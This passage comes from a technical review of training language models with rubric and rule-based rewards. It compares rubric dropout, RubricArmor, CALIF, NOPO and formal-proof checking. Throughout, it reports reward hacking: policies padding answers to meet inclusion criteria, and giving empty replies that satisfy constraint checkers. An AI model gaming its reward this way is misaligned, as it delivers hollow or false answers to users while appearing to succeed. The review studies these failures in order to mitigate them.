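The content of the rubrics offers an explanation. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from these 500 prompts by what they reward. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for specific statements, and the rest of this group covered items such as lists, disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% of the weight was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. (The other 1.1% fitted neither group.)

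After training, the policy met 42.5% of inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. Disclaimers and other safety advice increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Someone writing a rubric for nursemaid's elbow can foresee that an answer should mention ligaments, but is unlikely to think of adding "does not claim that the injury never happens twice". With such a rubric, an extra paragraph can raise the score by meeting another criterion, while the errors and padding in it usually don't lower the score.

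The trained policy may have made more false claims only because its longer answers contained more claims. When answers to the same prompt were compared across stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The judges' instructions tied the factual score to the number of errors, so the score could fall even if the error rate stayed the same.

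Those instructions may also exaggerate the preference for the untrained model. The judges had to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the training encouraged. No people compared the answers, so we don't know whether patients or doctors would share the judges' preference.

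The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's overall score was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the overall scores did not see them, so that balance can't explain the smaller loss. A more likely reason is that the HealthBench responses had grown less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

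Each setup had only one training run, and the analysis of criteria shows correlations rather than causes. The same pattern appeared in all four main runs and with all three judges, so its direction is fairly well supported. A direct test would train two policies on the same prompts, varying only the balance between inclusion and avoidance criteria.

### A better judge or an earlier stop

A stronger judge applies the existing criteria more accurately, but it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-OSS-120B, the fall in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Cost also limits the use of stronger judges, because a judge has to mark every rollout. Yang and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used to check their policies, costs at least 20 times as much per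 token as GPT-4o mini.

Stopping in time is another option, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for it that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\big]$$

The two terms are the average log-probability per token of response $o$ without the rubric and with it. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

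In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Stopping the weak-judge medical runs at $\Delta$'s peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward. However, the panel's reward also comes from the rubric, so $\Delta$ doesn't protect against faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

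In the same measurements, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 from the panel with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the rubric was not in the prompt. Much of what rubric training teaches may therefore be which points to include, rather than new medical knowledge.

### Changing the rubric during training

Policies change during training, so a rubric can miss faults that appear only later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares responses to add criteria to the rubric during training, and *DR Tulu* also uses evolving rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed set of criteria against known tricks. All three methods change the rubric, not the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest rubric updates and extra negative criteria as next steps, but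 did not test whether either would have prevented the decline they measured.

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out a fraction $f$ of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The judge and the full rubric stay the same. The judge scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If one step leaves out the criterion about unrelated treatment, response A earns 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 and the padded response B earns 1.00. At steps that include that criterion, A scores higher.

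On average, this doesn't change which responses the update favours. Let $u_i$ be response $i$'s weighted score minus the group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. The reward becomes noisiest for a response that owes its lead to one heavily weighted criterion, and less so for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they call it an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

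They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600, when the policies had usually passed their peak.

| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
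|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical setup with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, but the other scored 23.1, which is no improvement. The 8B model's gains in science, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are larger than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs, although each comes from a single run.

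Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the later average with 50% dropout. Stopping training at that peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, but the developer would need a reliable signal to find it. Even with dropout, GPT-4o mini credited 29.5% of the science criteria against Sonnet's judgement, compared with 37.3% without it.

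Many rubrics also contain overlapping criteria, so when one drops out, another can keep rewarding the same shortcut. In the full rubric for nursemaid's elbow, three criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after age 5. If each drops out half the time, all three disappear together in one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. The largest gain came from the later pair of 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair, which is not counted among the six, ordinary dropout was 1.1 points better.

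Dropping criteria worked better than changing their weights. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts in a group differ, scored 27.0 on the medical test, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. Dropping too many criteria also lowered the score, to 27.7 at 60% dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that repairs a rubric before it is used to reward the policy. A language model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion. A judge then checks that the response has a serious defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row pass without an accepted revision.

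In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks, while the revised rubric also checks the location. The same process could catch the false claim in response D if the attacking model generated that claim.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better response the higher score in 77.09% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 73.97% for the best competing method, which refines criteria without attacking them. The number of criteria hardly grew, for example from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

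The attack has to produce an actual response. When the model only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.69%, partly because some revisions seem to have penalised good answers. When it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.80%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with each type of rubric and evaluated them with GPT-4.1. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. The length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

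| Policy | Before training | Directly written rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

The lead over other rubrics is clear for the smallest policy but only 0.28 points for Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. They show that the gains survive corrections for length and style, but they do not count undeserved credits during training. A language model also confirms each defect, so its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

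AlpacaEval 2 compares whole responses without showing the judge the training rubric. Even the directly written rubrics improved all three policies on it, whereas the judges in the medical study preferred the untrained model once they no longer saw the rubric. The two studies differ in their prompts, judges and length of training. Rubric size may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues used the RubricHub collection, whose medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, and a short answer can meet only a few of them.

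## Can the task be rewritten so that a rule applies again?

Using rubrics keeps the long answer but replaces the rule with a judge. A developer can instead keep the rule and change the task until a program can check the policy's output. The check then covers only part of the original task, so how well this works depends on what the new task leaves out.

### Hiding a step and offering nine versions of it

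Suppose a chemistry textbook asks students to explain what happens when they add ammonia to copper sulphate. The model answer is a paragraph with three equations, and no program can reliably compare another explanation with it. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, turn such answers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 hides an important step and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The policy sees the question, the rest of the solution and the options, and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the hidden step. Here that step is

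$$\mathrm{NH_3 + H_2O \rightleftharpoons NH_4^+ + OH^-}$$

Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 such tasks from textbook answers, olympiad proofs and programming problems without tests. They added them to the training data of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had stopped improving when trained on an existing RLVR collection.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 |
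| 333 steps on the existing collection | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
| 156 further steps on the same collection | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| 270 further steps with the new tasks added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

Most of the benchmarks aren't multiple choice, so the policy learned more than how to pick options. However, the run with new tasks was longer, and any fresh problems might have helped. A test on a smaller model partly addresses this, since problems generated by hand-written programs worked well in mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science, compared with 3.48 for the converted texts.

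The policy learns to recognise a missing step, which is easier than writing one. Lu and colleagues print three of the wrong options for the ammonia question, and two of them have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on each side of the equation, so a policy can reject them by counting. With only three options per question, most problems were too easy because the policy eliminated the flawed ones.

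With nine options, over 70% of the mathematics problems had both right and wrong answers among 16 rollouts. Lu and colleagues treat such problems as effective for training, but a policy guessing at random would produce both right and wrong answers 85% of the time. The benchmark gains are therefore better evidence that the problems are useful for training than the 70% figure is.

They also tried asking the policy to write the hidden step and using a judge to compare it with the original. More than 83% of the problems then had no correct rollout, largely because the policy solved the whole problem from the start instead of filling the gap.

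The form of the options can also give the answer away. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, keeps the options within 10% to 15% of one another in length. It then discards questions that a second model can confidently answer without seeing the video. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) gives an example of a question that has no single answer without its options: "Which of the following is a fruit?"

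*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses a simpler conversion. The policy sees two finished responses and must give the letter of the better one, which trains it to judge writing rather than produce it. This works for any kind of text, but someone must already know which response is better, and a blind guess is right half the time.

### Predicting the next token

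Every text contains short answers that a program can check, because the next token is known at each point. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses these tokens as reference answers. In its example, the policy reads "Electric force grows with charge", reasons about what comes next and puts "size" in a box. It earns a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends where a token ends.

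A single token is much easier to match than a long text. If the policy predicts it correctly 40% of the time, 98% of groups of eight samples contain both successes and failures.

But "magnitude" earns nothing, even though it would be just as good a continuation as "size". *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises this objection, noting that a text can have many valid continuations. The policy therefore earns the most by always predicting the most common one. The policy also never has to write a paragraph, since each new prediction starts from the original text.

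Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. The table shows its accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

| Model | Easy tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Trained, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

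Most of the rise from 3.31 to 45.11 probably comes from the model learning what the unusual task requires. The gain over direct prediction is 3.3 to 4.1 points, and it requires generating a chain of thought for every predicted token.

On MMLU-Pro, training raised the score from 68.9 to 71.1 when the model reasoned before answering. Dong and colleagues also report a gain of about 22 points over a 32-billion-parameter model, but that model answered without reasoning, and their table implies a gap of only 14.6 points.

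The trained model also scored higher at the start of further RLVR (56.3 compared with 51.2) and at the end (58.3 compared with 52.7). That test had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. All the training text was competition mathematics, where the next token often depends on a calculation, so the results provide little evidence about letters or essays.

*LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to models that process each token through several internal loops instead of writing out their reasoning. A 2.6-billion-parameter model gained 3.58 points on hard tokens while its average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.76% to 85.36%.

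### Requirements that a program can test

Many requests include conditions such as a maximum length or a required word, which a short program can check in any text. IFEval and the newer IFBench test models on such constraints, and developers also use the checks as training rewards. But a response can meet every constraint without answering the request.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of LLM judges rated the model's answer to one question 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00.

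To test whether training encourages such replies, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with GRPO on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. They compared a reward based only on meeting the constraints with their own method, CALIF. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well each response answered the request.

| Training | Constraints met on IFBench | Response quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
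| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five configurations with the constraint reward. On prompts where training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 under CALIF. A language model assigned the grades, but results on three benchmarks that use rubrics were consistent with them. The constraint-trained models beat the untrained ones in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF's models did so in 40.

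CALIF measures how probable the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. A frozen copy of the original model computes $\ell$, the average log-probability per token. Before training, the same model writes one response with the constraints and one without them, and their values, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the limits. If $v$ is the share of constraints that the response meets, the reward is

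$$r=\begin{cases}v & \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \ell_0\le \ell\le \ell_1\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

The answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is unlikely by itself as a response to the question, so it should fall below $\ell_0$ and miss the bonus. There is also an upper limit because rewarding likelihood directly taught the policy to repeat phrases, since repetition makes text very predictable.

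GRPO can magnify a bonus as small as 0.1. If all eight rollouts meet the constraints and four earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. If four rollouts fail the constraints completely and two of the other four earn the bonus, the compliant rollouts get +1.09 with the bonus and +0.90 without it. The bonus therefore matters most once the policy usually complies.

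CALIF kept only 43% of the constraint reward's gain in compliance. Some of the other 57% was probably empty compliance, but the results don't show how much.

Another remedy is to add an LLM judge to the code checks. *VerIF* (2025) used both to reward a model in training, and the model scored 84.5% on IFEval. A model trained with code checks alone scored 74.7%, although IFEval tests only what code can check. Two versions trained without the code checks scored 76.2% and 81.7%.

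### Splitting an answer into claims

A long factual answer has no single correct wording, but each claim in it is either true or false. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual procedure for checking these claims. A language model divides the answer into short claims, a search engine retrieves documents for each one, and a language model labels each claim by whether the documents support it. A program then computes a score from the labels.

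The choice of formula matters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines precision as the share of an answer's claims that are true, and treats coverage of the relevant facts and overall quality as separate aims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two rewards from earlier work. One increases with the number of supported claims and also accounts for relevance, as judged by an LLM. The model receives the other only if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer.

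The table shows simplified versions applied to three invented answers about nursemaid's elbow. For precision, a claim counts as true only if the documents support it.

| Answer | Precision | Supported claims | Nothing contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the correct age range | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten claims, nine supported and one contradicted | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten claims, eight supported and two not covered by the documents | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8 | 1 |

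Precision gives a higher score to the single sentence, while a count of supported claims gives a higher score to the answer with a false claim. The all-or-nothing reward cannot distinguish a useful answer from a nearly empty one. It is also harder to earn with a longer answer, so a policy can raise its reward by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time and one with 30 claims 21% of the time.

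This conversion restores a rule only for the last step, since language models still extract the claims and judge the evidence. It is also slow. A training step with 512 rollouts of ten claims each would require a search and a verdict for each of 5,120 claims, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes existing methods as too slow for online reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids searching during training by using a prepared checklist and a reward model for truthfulness, but the reward then depends partly on a learned judge again.

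### Writing proofs as code

Converting a proof into a form that a rule can check loses less of the original task. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean would therefore reject the bad proof that checks only ten cases before concluding that $n^3-n$ is always divisible by 6.

The Lean statement may still differ in meaning from the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives one correct and two flawed Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One flawed version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so every rollout would get a reward of 0 however good the policy was.

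The other flawed version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem requires a single point whose value is at least as high as all the others. With the order reversed, each point needs only some point whose value is at least as high, which can be the point itself. The statement is then trivially true, so the policy would get a reward of 1 with almost no work. Lean's verdict would be correct in both cases. The paper reports that current translation systems accept all three versions.

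Smaller changes can also alter a problem. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns of formal statements that assume $x>0$ where the problem allows $x\ge 0$, or that require only a number with certain properties when the problem requires the smallest one.

Translating the policy's informal proof into Lean adds a further risk, because the translator may repair mistakes. Experts judged *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, unfaithful to the student's meaning on 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it because the Lean code would not compile otherwise. It did so despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

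The system was not used to train a policy, but the same behaviour in a reward would produce false positives. These would be concentrated among wrong steps, where they do the most harm. A policy that writes Lean directly avoids this problem, although its proof is harder for most people to read.

Even a valid proof of a correct theorem may not confirm the argument that the policy wrote, because it can reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) says that the field has no precise test for whether a formal proof follows the written reasoning. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to check the meaning of statements by comparing details such as the objects involved and the direction of each implication. It accepts a statement only if the total score and the most important individual scores exceed a threshold. A developer who uses a fixed set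 of problems can instead have people check each statement once, before training.

### Checks that can only reject

A word limit, a short list of unit tests and a format rule all test necessary conditions. A response that fails one is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call such checks one-sided in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, where they measured several of them on Qwen3-4B's answers before training.

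| Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Format and domain constraints, ZebraLogic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model looking for errors, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests catch about the same share of faulty programs on both programming benchmarks. But a much larger share of the programs that pass are wrong on TACO, because the model solves few TACO problems.

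Xu and colleagues propose to learn only from rejections. Suppose three of eight programs pass the public tests, but one of the three has a fault that the tests miss. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +1.29 and so reinforces the faulty one. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) reinforces none of them and makes the five rejected programs less probable. If $c$ of the $G$ rollouts pass, it minimises

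$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i=0}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\right),\qquad \Delta_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

$\Delta_i$ measures how much more probable the rejected response has become than it was under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The pressure on a response weakens once it is much less probable than it was originally. If $\beta$ is 1, a response that has become ten times less probable receives 18% of the initial pressure.

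The factor $c/G$ is 3/8 in the example and 0 if every program fails. Penalising failures gives the policy no information about what to do instead, so NOPO learns only when the group also contains responses that passed.

The results depend on how many attempts the policy gets. The table gives the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 1, 16 and 512 attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
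|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

With many attempts, NOPO solves problems that the original model never solved, while GRPO does worse than the original model. But on the first attempt, GRPO scores more than ten points higher than NOPO. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's first-attempt score fell from 26.03 to 25.33.

GRPO's first-attempt result is what the theory of random errors predicts, although Xu and colleagues argue that accepted answers are too unreliable to reinforce. A check that never rejects a correct answer has a true-positive rate of 1, so J equals the share of wrong answers that it rejects. On CodeContests, J is therefore about 0.91, which leaves a strong signal. The case for ignoring accepted answers is stronger when J is low or the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the check accepts.

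NOPO is most useful when a better check can later select one of many attempts, but someone who asks for a letter usually reads only one response. Xu and colleagues tested it on code, logic and mathematics, but not on prose. A word limit is also a one-sided check, so NOPO would neither reward nor discourage a reply that has the right length but says nothing.

### Correcting sentence length beside a rubric

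In writing tasks, a program can help by measuring features that a judge overlooks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories, using rubrics they optimised to rank expert human writing above language models' writing. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. But its sentences grew to an average of 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals.

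They then multiplied the rubric reward by a surface score, which ordinary code computes from 12 features $f$ of the text:

$$r=r_{\mathrm{rubric}}\times\frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12}s_f$$

Each $s_f$ is 1 if the feature is within one standard deviation of its value in the human continuation of the same story. Beyond that, it falls linearly to a fixed minimum at four standard deviations. For example, suppose sentence length had a standard deviation of five words and the minimum were zero. If the human continuation averaged 17 words per sentence and the model's averaged 27, the model would score 0.67 for sentence length. The reward would fall by only 3%, because sentence length is one of 12 features.

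| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length, in words | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Variation in sentence length (standard deviation) | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
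| Surface score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code brought the most distorted features much closer to the human values without lowering the rubric score. It had little effect on dashes, and the share of distinct words moved slightly further from the human value.

Multiplying the two scores also limits how far the policy can exploit the code. Nonsense with human-like sentence lengths could get full marks from the code, but a low rubric score would still keep its reward low. RLVRR instead averages its style checks with its content reward, so good style can partly make up for poor content.

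The surface score still penalises a good continuation that uses shorter sentences than the original. In a blind comparison, Li and colleagues preferred the rubric-trained policy's stories to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 cases, but they were rating their own system. The comparison also did not test whether the code reward improved the stories further.
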